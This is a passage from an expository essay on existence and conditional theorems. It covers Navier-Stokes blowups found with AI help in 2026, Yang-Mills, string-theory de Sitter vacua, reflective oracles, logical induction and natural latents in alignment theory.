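Particle physicists had also expected the result for decades, and could accept it because they treat their theories as approximations that hold only above some very short distance a. If a stays above zero, φ⁴ theory does interact, and in the usual calculations the largest possible strength of the interaction at a distance L falls off like 1/ln(L/a). If a is 10⁻³⁵ metres, the scale at which gravity should become quantum, and L is 10⁻¹⁸ metres, near the limit of present colliders, then ln(L/a) is only about 39, so the interaction can still be substantial.

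Experiments support this attitude. The calculated and measured values of the electron's magnetism agree to about one part in a trillion. The calculation uses the first few terms of a series that probably diverges, as Freeman Dyson argued in 1952. Many physicists also expect the underlying theory to have the same trouble as φ⁴ at very short distances. The agreement shows that the approximation works at the energies tested, but it gives no reason to think that it approximates an exact mathematical object.

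The general theorems are harder to carry over to a theory with a shortest distance. Jost's proof, for example, does not apply directly because it uses the exact symmetries of relativity, which a grid breaks. A physicist who wants PCT symmetry in such a theory has to prove an approximate version or rely on measurements like the one at CERN.

### Yang-Mills theory

Yang-Mills theories describe, among other things, the gluons that hold protons together. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems, one of which is to construct these theories in four dimensions. The construction must work for every compact simple symmetry group and satisfy requirements at least as strong as Wightman's. The solver must also prove that each theory has a mass gap, a number Δ > 0 such that every state other than the vacuum has energy at least Δ.

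Two findings give good reason to expect a positive answer, although neither is a mathematical construction of these theories. In 1973 David Gross, Frank Wilczek and David Politzer discovered that the force in these theories gets weaker at short distances, so the theories should become easier to handle as the grid shrinks, the reverse of φ⁴. Computer simulations of quarks and gluons on a grid also reproduce the proton's mass to within a few per cent.

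The Yang-Mills problem was still open in early September 2026, when six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems remained unsolved, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The proofs that Alpöge and colleagues released on 20 November concern fluids and the Riemann hypothesis and do not address it. Theorems that assume a four-dimensional Yang-Mills theory with a mass gap remain conditional until someone finishes constructing one.

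### What a fluid singularity would have to look like

The Navier-Stokes equations describe the velocity u and pressure p of a fluid with viscosity ν:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f,  ∇·u = 0.

The second equation keeps the fluid incompressible, and f is an outside force such as gravity. The missing object was a singular solution, or blowup, which is a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth with finite energy but whose speed grows without bound as time approaches a finite value T. For most of a century mathematicians didn't know whether one existed, so they proved properties that any blowup would have to have.

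Scaling gave them a place to start. If u(x, t) solves the equations without a force, so does κu(κx, κ²t) for every positive κ. In 1934 Jean Leray therefore suggested looking for a flow that keeps its shape while it shrinks and speeds up:

u(x, t) = (T − t)^(−1/2) U(x/√(T − t)).

Jindřich Nečas, Michael Růžička and Vladimír Šverák proved in 1996 that U must be zero if the integral of |U|³ is finite. Tai-Peng Tsai soon extended this to profiles that satisfy only a local bound on their energy.

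Other theorems restricted the remaining possibilities. By a result of Luis Caffarelli, Robert Kohn and Louis Nirenberg from 1982, the singular points are too sparse to fill even a curve in spacetime. Luis Escauriaza, Gregory Seregin and Šverák proved in 2003 that without a force, the integral of |u|³ must become unbounded near a singularity. Tao (2019), in *Quantitative bounds for critically bounded solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations*, added a rate: at infinitely many times approaching T, the cube root of that integral must be at least about

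(log log log 1/(T − t))^c

for some positive constant c. A triple logarithm grows absurdly slowly, but before this there was no rate at all.

Specialists also classify singularities by how fast the fluid's speed grows. In a Type I singularity, the speed never exceeds some constant times (T − t)^(−1/2), the rate in Leray's formula. In a Type II singularity, it grows faster. For Type I, *Quantitative regularity for the Navier-Stokes equations via spatial concentration* (2020) improves Tao's triple logarithm to a single one. It also proves that the quantity Tao bounded grows no faster than a single logarithm in certain flows that repeat themselves at ever smaller scales, if such flows exist. By then, several groups had excluded Type I singularities in flows that are symmetric about an axis.

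Attempts to prove that flows always stay smooth mostly used conservation of energy and general estimates on the nonlinear term (u·∇)u. In *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*, Tao (2014) altered that term so that the energy law and essentially all of those estimates still held, then constructed a solution that blows up, which showed that those tools alone cannot prove smoothness.

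### The two blowups of 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a singular solution to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations with a force. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) restate the theorem in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*. For every viscosity there is a smooth force, zero outside a bounded region, and a flow that starts from rest, stays smooth until time 1, keeps its energy bounded and becomes infinitely fast at a single point as time approaches 1.

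The hard part of producing a blowup with a force f is keeping f smooth at the singular moment. Any incompressible flow that becomes singular solves the equation for some f, namely whatever is left over when the flow is substituted into the left side. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, describes a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa devised for related equations, which adds finer and finer ripples to the flow. Each ripple makes the flow more singular but requires very little extra force. In OpenAI's solution, ripples around a spinning central jet turn a singular leftover into a smooth one. In the version that Lei and Ren (2026) give in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, the jet's speed grows like (1 − t)^(−(1+δ)/2), with δ below 1/200. The exponent's magnitude is thus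 between 0.5 and 0.5025, which makes the singularity Type II by a very small margin.

OpenAI also released a Lean proof, which Hansen (2026) argues in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* does not correspond to the company's written proof. If so, the written proof needs repair, but the Lean theorem still stands. Lei and Ren's proof is self-contained.

The official prize problem allows a force, so OpenAI's result answers it, but many specialists wanted a blowup without one. "The most important problem is unsolved," Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago said in September in Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*. By then, Constantin and colleagues had proved that OpenAI's design cannot work without a force.

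1. If the force is zero, or analytic (given near each point by a convergent power series), then the flow is analytic in space at every moment before the singular time.
2. OpenAI's flow is exactly symmetric about an axis in a small core. An analytic flow with such a core has to be symmetric everywhere.
3. A flow that is symmetric everywhere and obeys the same limits on its growth stays smooth, so there is no blowup.

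For every positive ε, Lei and Ren construct a singular flow of the same general design, with some initial motion and a force that stays below ε everywhere. The force can be arbitrarily weak, but with this design it can't be zero, so these approximations don't establish that a singular flow with no force exists.

On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, using Claude, proved that blowup can occur without any force, starting from smooth motion confined to a bounded region, and released a Lean proof. They computed an approximate solution numerically and then proved that an exact one lies nearby. Tao (2026) outlines the method in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

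Arguments of this type often come down to one inequality. Suppose the approximate solution misses the equations by at most ε. To correct it, we solve a linear problem, which can magnify errors by at most a factor K, and there is a remaining quadratic term of size at most M times the square of the correction. If

4K²Mε < 1,

then repeatedly updating the correction converges, and the exact solution is within 2Kε of the approximate one. So a small ε is not enough by itself. It must be small compared with 1/(K²M), and bounding K is often the difficult part. OpenAI's design has no such correction that removes the force, since the theorem of Constantin and colleagues rules it out.

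### Which fluid theorems gained a witness

Lei and Ren describe the November solution as Type I and discretely self-similar. A discretely self-similar flow repeats itself when we magnify it by one particular factor, and its shape can change between repeats. The 1996 theorem did not rule out such a solution because it concerned Leray's flows, which would look the same under every magnification.

Several older theorems now apply to an actual flow. The integral of |u|³ in the November solution must grow at least as fast as Tao's bound requires. The solution is Type I and has no force, so it cannot be symmetric about any axis. This follows from work done about 17 years earlier and needed no new proof. The 1982 theorem on sparse singular points applies to both new solutions.

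Theorems that assume one of Leray's exactly self-similar singularities, with a finite integral of |U|³, have been vacuous since 1996. Theorems about unforced, axially symmetric Type I singularities are also vacuous. The November proof did the same to every theorem that assumes all smooth unforced flows stay smooth. Zhang (2026), in *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations*, notes that nobody knows whether unforced, axially symmetric flows can blow up. Any such blow-up would now have to be Type II.

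A theorem that rules out objects with certain properties can still be useful after someone constructs a similar object, because it identifies features the constructed object must have. In a paper that appeared on 19 November, Zhang proved that singular flows with a list of properties do not exist, with or without a smooth force. The properties closely resembled those of OpenAI's solution. The next day Xiao Ren asked whether OpenAI's flow has one of them, a bound on how quickly the ripples vary around the axis. It does not, so the theorem did not cover it. Zhang then proved a version without that condition, but had not finished checking whether the flow meets another condition, a limit on how sharply the ripples vary in the other directions. Since OpenAI's flow exists, it must violate at least one condition of any correct theorem of this kind.

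### String vacua with positive energy

Astronomers discovered in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is that empty space has a small positive energy, about 10⁻¹²² in the natural units of quantum gravity. A universe that contains only this energy is called de Sitter space.

String theory, a proposed theory of quantum gravity, needs extra dimensions, usually six, that are too small to see. Their shape and the magnetic-like fluxes through them affect the energy of empty space. Each stable or very long-lived arrangement is called a vacuum, and an often-quoted estimate of their number is 10^500. Steven Weinberg argued in 1987 that galaxies could not form if the vacuum energy were much larger than it is. With enough vacua, some would have a suitably tiny energy, and observers could exist only in those. This "landscape" argument assumes that string theory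 has a great many de Sitter vacua, which have positive energy, but nobody has fully established that even one exists.

Shamit Kachru, Renata Kallosh, Andrei Linde and Sandip Trivedi proposed a recipe in 2003, known as KKLT. The fluxes first fix the shape of the extra dimensions. Quantum effects then fix their overall size σ, but the resulting vacuum has negative energy. Finally, an object called an anti-brane, placed at the end of a long, narrow throat in the extra dimensions, adds positive energy. The total is

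V(σ) = (aAe^(−aσ)/2σ²)(aAσe^(−aσ)/3 + W₀ + Ae^(−aσ)) + D/σ³.

The constant W₀ comes from the fluxes, A and a from the quantum effects, and D from the anti-brane. KKLT's sample values were W₀ = −10⁻⁴, A = 1, a = 0.1 and D = 3 × 10⁻⁹. Without the anti-brane term, V has its minimum near σ = 113.6, where it is about −2.00 × 10⁻¹⁵. The anti-brane adds about 2.05 × 10⁻¹⁵ there, which shifts the minimum slightly and raises it to just above zero.

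Such a vacuum would eventually decay, but it could last far longer than the age of the universe. However, the margin in the example is thin, and the formula leaves out many smaller effects. The recipe works only if those effects are small enough.

In 2018 Georges Obied, Hirosi Ooguri, Lev Spodyneiko and Cumrun Vafa conjectured that it can't work. They proposed that in any consistent theory of quantum gravity,

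|∇V| ≥ cV,

where c is a positive constant of order 1. At a minimum the slope is zero, so V cannot be positive there. Critics soon pointed out that the condition also seems to exclude the top of the Higgs field's energy curve, where the slope is zero and the energy is positive. A revised version later that year allows such peaks, provided V curves downwards steeply enough in some direction, but it still forbids minima with positive energy. If it is right, the energy now driving the expansion has to change with time. In 2025 the DESI galaxy survey reported hints of such a change. They fell short of a discovery, and a changing energy today wouldn't show that de Sitter vacua are impossible.

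Nobody has proved the conjecture. Its supporters point to theorems that exclude de Sitter vacua in simple settings, and to the lack of any example with all the corrections under control. In 2020 Xin Gao, Arthur Hebecker and Daniel Junghans also objected that in KKLT the throat that holds the anti-brane tends to be too large for the rest of the extra dimensions. Liam McAllister, Jakob Moritz, Richard Nally and Andreas Schachner in effect replied in 2024 with explicit shapes and fluxes that give de Sitter vacua of the KKLT type. They called these vacua candidates because they had computed several contributions only to leading order, and further corrections might remove the minima.

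Like Alpöge and Buckmaster, string theorists have to get from an approximate solution to an exact one, but this is harder for them. They can't yet bound all the corrections, and string theory has no complete definition that would determine exactly which equations a vacuum has to solve. If the 2018 conjecture is true, arguments that derive features of our universe from a population of de Sitter vacua in string theory are vacuous. Weinberg's limit would still hold, since it relies only on how galaxies form.

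## Weakening the requirements until an object satisfies them: agents that reason about agents

String theorists are still looking for an exact vacuum that meets their original requirements. Theorists who study agents that predict one another made more progress by weakening theirs. The agents they wanted seemed impossible because each agent's best strategy depended on the others' strategies, which in turn depended on its own. They solved this problem with an oracle that sometimes answers at random. A similar compromise later produced computable probabilities for unproved mathematical statements.

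### The grain of truth

Suppose some players repeat the same game forever. A strategy specifies what a player does after any history of past rounds, possibly by giving each action a probability. A Bayesian player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them as the game goes on, and always does what is best given those beliefs. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved that if these beliefs are compatible with the others' actual strategies, the players learn to predict one another. Play then comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. The beliefs are compatible if they contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player initially gives the others' actual strategies some positive probability, however small.

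To apply the theorem without assuming its conclusion, we need a class of strategies that contains its own best responses. If players give every strategy in the class positive probability and then optimise, the strategies they choose must also be in the class. A class that consists of a single Nash equilibrium qualifies, but leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all strategies is too large, because it is uncountable and a player can give positive probability to only countably many strategies.

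Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a small class of strategies that contains the best responses to its own members. In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. For each t, let g_t be the strategy that cooperates until round t or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. Once anyone has defected, every strategy in this class keeps defecting, so the best response is to defect too. Before that, a player only has to choose when to start defecting, and each choice corresponds to one of the g_t. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class.

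### Why best responses fall outside the class

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and Player 2 wins if they differ. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, considers a class of three strategies: always playing heads, always playing tails, and flipping a fair coin every round. Each player assigns some probability to each of the three.

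A best response for Player 1 is to choose either side in round 1 and then copy Player 2's first move forever. If Player 2 always plays the same side, this wins every later round, and if Player 2 flips a coin, no strategy does better. Player 2 can likewise play the opposite of Player 1's first move forever, but neither strategy is in the class.

Suppose both players open with heads. From round 2 on, Player 1 plays heads and Player 2 plays tails, so Player 1 loses every time. Player 1 has seen one head followed by only tails, which rules out both constant strategies and leaves only the coin flip. Every strategy does equally well against a coin flip, so Player 1 has no reason to change.

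Adding more strategies to the class doesn't solve the problem. For any strategy s that never randomises, some opposing strategy s′ computes the next move of s and beats it every round. If a player using s could learn to predict s′, they would do better by changing their play, so s would not be a best response. But if s is in the class, s′ should be too, since it needs only a few extra lines of code. Randomising doesn't help, because whenever a randomised strategy is a best response, so is any deterministic strategy that always picks one of the actions the randomised strategy might take.

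Nachbar calls a class of strategies neutral if, roughly, it ignores the payoffs, treats the players alike, survives trivial changes to a strategy, and includes a deterministic counterpart of each randomising strategy. For matching pennies and many other games, no beliefs about a neutral class let both players learn to predict every strategy in the class and also find a best response within it. In the published version, Nachbar (1997) states the result as each player choosing a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played. Nachbar (2003) generalises the theorem in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*.

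Kalai and Lehrer's theorem was still correct and still applied to small classes like the g_t. But it seemed unable to explain how players with open-minded beliefs reach an equilibrium.

### An oracle that may answer at random

An oracle, in computer science, is an imaginary device that programs can consult. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, introduced one that answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. A query consists of a program M, which may flip coins, and a fraction p. If M always stops and outputs 0 or 1, the oracle's answer O(M, p) must be

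- 1, if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p;
- 0, if M outputs 1 with probability less than p;
- either, possibly at random, if the probability is exactly p.

Without the last rule, a program could contradict the oracle. Let M ask the oracle whether M itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite:

M = 1 − O(M, 1/2).

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x is greater than 1/2, the oracle must answer 1 with certainty, so x = 1 and 1 − x = 0, a contradiction. If 1 − x is less than 1/2, the oracle must answer 0, so x = 0 and 1 − x = 1, another contradiction. So x must be 1/2. This is consistent because M then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the boundary at which the oracle may randomise.

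If a program M might never stop, the oracle answers as if M output 1 with some probability q, which is at least the chance that M outputs 1 and at most 1 minus the chance that it outputs 0. In effect, the oracle assigns the probability that M never stops to one of the outputs or splits it between them.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1, without simulating the other agents, which might be trying to simulate it. Let u₀ and u₁ be the actions' expected payoffs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program E that outputs 1 with probability

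(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2.

This is greater than 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks for O(E, 1/2) and takes whichever action the oracle names.

In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, and suppose Player 1 chooses heads with probability x and Player 2 with probability y. If a win pays 1 and a loss 0, Player 1's program outputs 1 with probability y and Player 2's with probability 1 − x. So Player 1 plays heads for certain if y is above 1/2 and tails if it is below, while Player 2 plays tails for certain if x is above 1/2 and heads if it is below. The only consistent solution is x = y = 1/2, the game's Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of a game comes from some reflective oracle.

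### Why a reflective oracle exists

The existence proof uses a fixed-point theorem that Shizuo Kakutani proved and Ky Fan extended to infinitely many dimensions. An oracle can be represented as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each query, giving the probability that the oracle answers 1. Any such list O determines how the programs would behave if they consulted it, and F(O) is the set of all lists that would answer correctly about that behaviour. An oracle O is reflective if O is in F(O), since its answers are then correct about programs that use those same answers.

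Kakutani's theorem guarantees such an O under three main conditions.

1. The set of all candidate lists is compact and convex. (In a convex set, any mixture of two members is also a member.)
2. Each F(O) is convex and has at least one member.
3. F has no sudden gaps: if some lists O₁, O₂, … approach O, and correct lists for them approach O′, then O′ is correct for O.

F(O) is convex because the oracle can randomise. For the program that does the opposite, F(x) contains only 1 when x is below 1/2 and only 0 when x is above 1/2. At x = 1/2 every answer from 0 to 1 is correct, so 1/2 is in F(1/2). If the oracle could not randomise, F(1/2) would contain only 0 and 1, which is not convex, and there would be no fixed point.

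To handle programs that never stop, the proof in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) also uses a list of guesses at each program's output probabilities. Each guess only has to agree with the guesses for the program's next step, so nobody has to run a program to the end.

This proof is non-constructive, but Leike and colleagues found a procedure that approaches a reflective oracle. At stage k it assigns approximate answers to the first k queries, in steps of 1/2^k, runs the programs for k steps and checks that nothing contradicts the answers so far. If it can't extend the earlier answers consistently, it goes back and changes one of them. The non-constructive proof guarantees that a consistent set of answers always exists, and because there are finitely many options at each stage, every answer converges.

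This makes the oracle limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the right answer but can't always determine how close they are. No reflective oracle is fully computable. If one were, a deterministic program could calculate the oracle's answer about the program's own behavior to within 1/3, then do the opposite. Because the program is deterministic, the oracle would have to answer 0 or 1 with certainty. A precision of 1/3 is enough to tell these answers apart, so the oracle would always be wrong about the program.

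### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues consider the class of everything that a program with access to a fixed reflective oracle can do. This class includes all computable strategies, a Bayesian player's predictions about the class, and best responses to those predictions.

To make predictions, the player must average the forecasts of all the programs, including those that sometimes fail to stop. The oracle fills in the missing probabilities. The player can find one of these by asking the oracle whether it is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. To choose an action, the player compares expected payoffs with one oracle query, as in matching pennies. Both steps use only a program and the oracle, so the resulting strategy is in the class the player considers. Without the oracle, a Bayesian player usually has to be more powerful than anything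 in that class.

This class isn't neutral, so Nachbar's theorem does not rule it out. Wyeth and colleagues show that the class lacks some of the deterministic strategies that Nachbar requires. Given a list of all the programs, a strategy can use the oracle in round t to find what the t-th program would do, and then do the opposite. This opposing strategy differs from every deterministic program in at least one round, so no deterministic strategy in the class can always choose an action that the opposing strategy could have chosen. The class is still closed under renaming the actions and other simple changes.

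Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised another objection in 2001. In matching pennies, rational players randomise only if both actions have exactly the same expected payoff. A tiny random change to the payoffs almost always breaks such a tie, and then the players either fail to predict each other or fail to optimise. Wyeth and colleagues reply that the oracle can create exact ties by how it fills in missing probabilities, and that their class does not allow payoffs to change by arbitrary real numbers. This answers the apparent contradiction, but the restriction on payoffs limits the theorem, since a payoff drawn from a continuous range is almost certainly uncomputable.

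The 2016 paper stated, without fully proving it, that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied immediately to Bayesian players with this class. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, write that the paper neither correctly formulated nor proved a full solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. They construct a strategy ζ in the class. For any other strategy in the class, ζ gives every history at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the other strategy gives it. If each player expects the others to use ζ and responds optimally, all the conditions of the 1993 theorem hold. Play therefore approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable repeated game that the players know.

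If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth is not enough for them to reach an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two players are unknowingly playing matching pennies. One repeats heads, heads, tails and the other always plays heads, so they win 2/3 and 1/3 of the rounds. If each is nearly certain that any change would earn them nothing forever, neither will experiment, and they never reach an equilibrium. To avoid this, Leike and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a possible world at random according to their current beliefs, acts optimally for it for a while, and then picks again. Players who do this explore enough to converge to approximate equilibria in any computable game.

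### Later work on reflective oracles

The reflective class also satisfies an assumption of another conditional result. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, plans by considering every computable environment and giving simpler ones more weight. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues, including Hutter, proposed Self-AIXI, which replaces most of this planning with predictions of its own future actions. Their argument that Self-AIXI comes to act as well as AIXI assumes that its strategy is among those it considers possible for itself, but they gave no class for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues showed that it is true for the reflective class. The argument also assumes something about what Self-AIXI would do in situations it never reaches, and nobody had shown that any combination of strategies and environments satisfies that assumption.

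Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extend self-prediction to groups of agents. They first assume a grain of truth and work out how the agents behave, then use reflective oracles to construct agents that satisfy the assumption. Because such an agent treats its own choices as evidence about similar agents, it can cooperate with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma.

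Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, applies the idea to predicting a sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit repeats the one before, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. Kusum compares an ideal predictor with a hypothesis that uses the rule for even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts for odd ones. With a reflective oracle, this hypothesis is among those the predictor already considers. If describing it takes k bits, including a fixed overhead, the product of the probabilities that the predictor gives to the correct even bits never falls below 1/2^k. The predictor can therefore give the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most k times, however long the sequence.

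All these results assume that everyone uses the same oracle. Suppose two players win only if they choose the same side of a coin. Both choosing heads and both choosing tails are equilibria, and each comes from a different reflective oracle. If one player consults a "heads" oracle and the other a "tails" oracle, both expect to match but don't. Nachbar warned that players who both predict and optimise must be well coordinated before the game begins, and a shared oracle is one way to coordinate them. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify in general, though they suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

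### Probabilities for unproved statements

A single reasoner faces a related problem with mathematics. Before anyone calculates a distant digit of π, it seems reasonable to give it a 10 per cent chance of being a 7. But the digit follows from the definition of π, and under the usual rules of probability, anything that follows logically from what we already accept must have probability 1. A reasoner who obeys those rules can therefore never be unsure of a theorem, however long its proof.

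In 2013 Hutter, John Lloyd, Kee Siong Ng and William Uther turned a list of desired properties for probabilities of logical statements into exact requirements and proved that probabilities satisfying them exist. But some natural properties, including the three below, conflict if we also want a program to find the probabilities.

- **Coherence.** The probabilities obey the usual rules, so provable statements get 1 and refutable ones get 0.
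- **Learning from examples.** The probability that every number has some property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the numbers up to n all have it. (Haim Gaifman studied this condition in the 1960s.)
- **Approximation.** A program can produce guesses that approach each probability.

If a computer can check the property for each number, coherence gives every individual case probability 1 or 0. By the second wish, "every number has this property" gets probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Repeating the argument for statements with more layers of "for every" and "there is" gives every true statement of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one 0. But no program can approach all these values, even if it can revise its guesses forever. For example, no such program can eventually settle on the right answer, for every computer program, to whether that program stops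 on all inputs.

Dropping the second requirement is not enough if the reasoner must be coherent from the start. A program that computed coherent probabilities could separate all provable statements from all refutable ones, which no program can do, so a computable reasoner can at best become coherent over time.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues replaced the list of desired properties with a single requirement. They treated probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every share, while a separate process keeps proving theorems.

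A trader is a polynomial-time strategy for buying and selling shares. We calculate what its holdings would be worth under every assignment of truth values that the theorems proved so far have not ruled out. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit.

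Several of the old wishes follow from this requirement. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could buy low, sell high and make 20 cents each time, so every price must settle down. If a statement cost 50 cents and its negation 40 cents, a trader could buy both for 90 cents and be sure of $1, so such gaps must disappear too. (Some decision theorists have also looked to logical inductors for mathematical counterfactuals.)

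The construction sets each day's prices in three steps.

1. Take the first n efficient traders on day n, from a list of them all.
2. Limit how much each can lose, scale down their trades and combine them into one large trader.
3. Find prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 1/2^n dollars that day, whatever turns out to be true.

The combined trader's total gains then never exceed $1. This means no trader on the list can exploit the market. If one could, the combined trader could too, because it includes a fixed share of that trader's gains and the other traders' total losses are limited.

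Step 3 needs another fixed-point theorem, Brouwer's. Consider an adjustment that takes any set of prices, raises the price of each share that the combined trader wants to buy, lowers the price of each share that it wants to sell, and keeps all prices between $0 and $1. By Brouwer's theorem, this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make a profit. For example, if the trader wants to buy 0.6 − p shares at price p, the unchanged price is 60 cents, and no one trades.

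Brouwer's theorem requires the trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 cents or more would leave no safe price, just as the program that does the opposite of what is predicted leaves no safe yes-or-no answer. The definition therefore excludes traders whose orders jump. A trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 has to change its orders gradually as the price changes, and it also needs a spending limit.

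*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the theorem that a computable logical inductor exists for any process that proves theorems, and calls this a "partial solution". The reasoner is coherent only in the limit, not on any given day. Traders that need more than polynomial time may still be able to exploit it. By the argument above, the reasoner also can't satisfy Gaifman's condition.

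The construction is extremely slow because it finds suitable prices by brute force. With only 100 statements and prices in whole cents, there are more than 10^200 combinations of prices to try, and checking one may mean considering 2^100 combinations of true and false. Like a reflective oracle's approximations, the prices eventually get arbitrarily close to their limits, but no method, however fast, can always calculate when. If a program could calculate, for every statement, a day after which the price stays within 25 cents of its limit, it could separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, which no program can do.

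### From the theorems to trained systems

Both compromises produced existence theorems, so the later results about reflective oracles and logical inductors are not vacuous. Neither has yet led to a widely used method for aligning AI systems. Leike and colleagues called their solution "purely theoretical", but thought its computable approximations could lead to practical approaches. Christiano and Leike later co-wrote a 2017 paper that made learning from human comparisons a practical way to train AI systems. That method became a standard part of alignment work, but it doesn't use reflective oracles.

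Meulemans and colleagues see a closer connection with current AI agents, since the models behind them can predict both what will happen and what the agent itself will do. This makes embedded agents a plausible theoretical model of such systems. But the convergence theorems assume exact Bayesian updating and beliefs that include the true situation, and nobody has proved that a trained model comes close enough to meeting either assumption for the theorems' conclusions to apply.

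## A theorem that failed and was proved again: natural latents

Two alignment researchers, John Wentworth and David Lorell, have built a programme of conditional results around natural latents, which exist for some data and not for others. A latent is a hidden variable that explains what someone observes, such as the temperature of a gas or the bias of a coin. If one agent's concept is a natural latent, then any other agent that makes the same predictions, and fully explains them, has enough information to work out that concept. This could help people and AI systems understand each other even if they represent the world very differently.

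In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published a proof connecting two versions of the definition of natural latents, and they expected to base nearly all their later work on it. Two readers found a fatal flaw in the proof. A year after the first proof, Lorell posted a computer-checked proof of the same connection, with a much weaker bound.

### Mediation and redundancy

Let X and Y be two observations. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent L natural if it meets two conditions.

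- **Mediation.** Once we know L, X tells us nothing more about Y.
- **Redundancy.** We can work out L from X alone, and also from Y alone.

For example, let X and Y be the detailed states of two separate regions of a gas at equilibrium. We can estimate the temperature precisely from either region, and once we know it, we learn almost nothing about one region from the details of the other. So temperature should be roughly a natural latent.

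To make "roughly" precise, we write H(L | X) for the average uncertainty about L, in bits, that remains once we know X, and I(X; Y | L) for the average number of bits we learn about Y from X when we already know L. L is an approximate natural latent if I(X; Y | L), H(L | X) and H(L | Y) are all small.

The basic theorem concerns two latents. If M satisfies mediation and R satisfies redundancy, at least approximately, then M nearly determines R:

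H(R | M) ≤ I(X; Y | M) + H(R | X) + H(R | Y).

To see why, take someone who knows M but not R. Learning X would leave them with at most H(R | X) bits of uncertainty about R, so X must supply the rest. But Y almost determines R, so all but at most H(R | Y) bits of the information they gain about R from X is also information about Y. Since they already know M, they can gain only I(X; Y | M) bits about Y from X.

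### Translating one agent's concepts into another's

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of the same world. The translation theorem makes three assumptions.

1. Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the data into X and Y.
2. They give every combination of X and Y the same probability.
3. Each has a latent that satisfies mediation.

Alice then wants to be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent he uses. Wentworth and Lorell proved that she can be sure exactly when her latent is natural. If it is natural, the inequality applies with Bob's latent as M and hers as R. Conversely, if she can be sure, her latent must be recoverable from X alone and from Y alone, because Bob could use either as his latent and trivially satisfy mediation. This recoverability is the redundancy condition.

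The theorem proves that a translation exists but gives no way to find it. The agents still have to work out which words or internal signals refer to which latents.

Small disagreements about predictions can do a lot of harm, although small errors in mediation and redundancy do little. Disagreement is usually measured by the KL divergence from P to Q, which is the average of log₂(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. Suppose Alice thinks that X and Y are both blank 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise contain the same random string of a million bits. Bob agrees, except that he gives the string a chance of only one in a billion. The KL divergence between their predictions is below 0.02 bits in both directions. Alice's natural latent is the shared string, when there is one, and it has about 1,000 bits of entropy in her model. Bob can use a latent that never changes, which has an error of only about 0.001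 bits in his model, even though nobody could recover the string from it.

### Data with and without a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell point out that natural latents do not always exist, either exactly or to within a given error. An exact natural latent exists if and only if there are functions f and g such that f(X) always equals g(Y), and X and Y are independent given that shared value. The data must therefore fall into blocks, as in this table of probabilities.

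| | Y = 1 | Y = 2 | Y = 3 | Y = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X = 1** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X = 2** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X = 3** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| **X = 4** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

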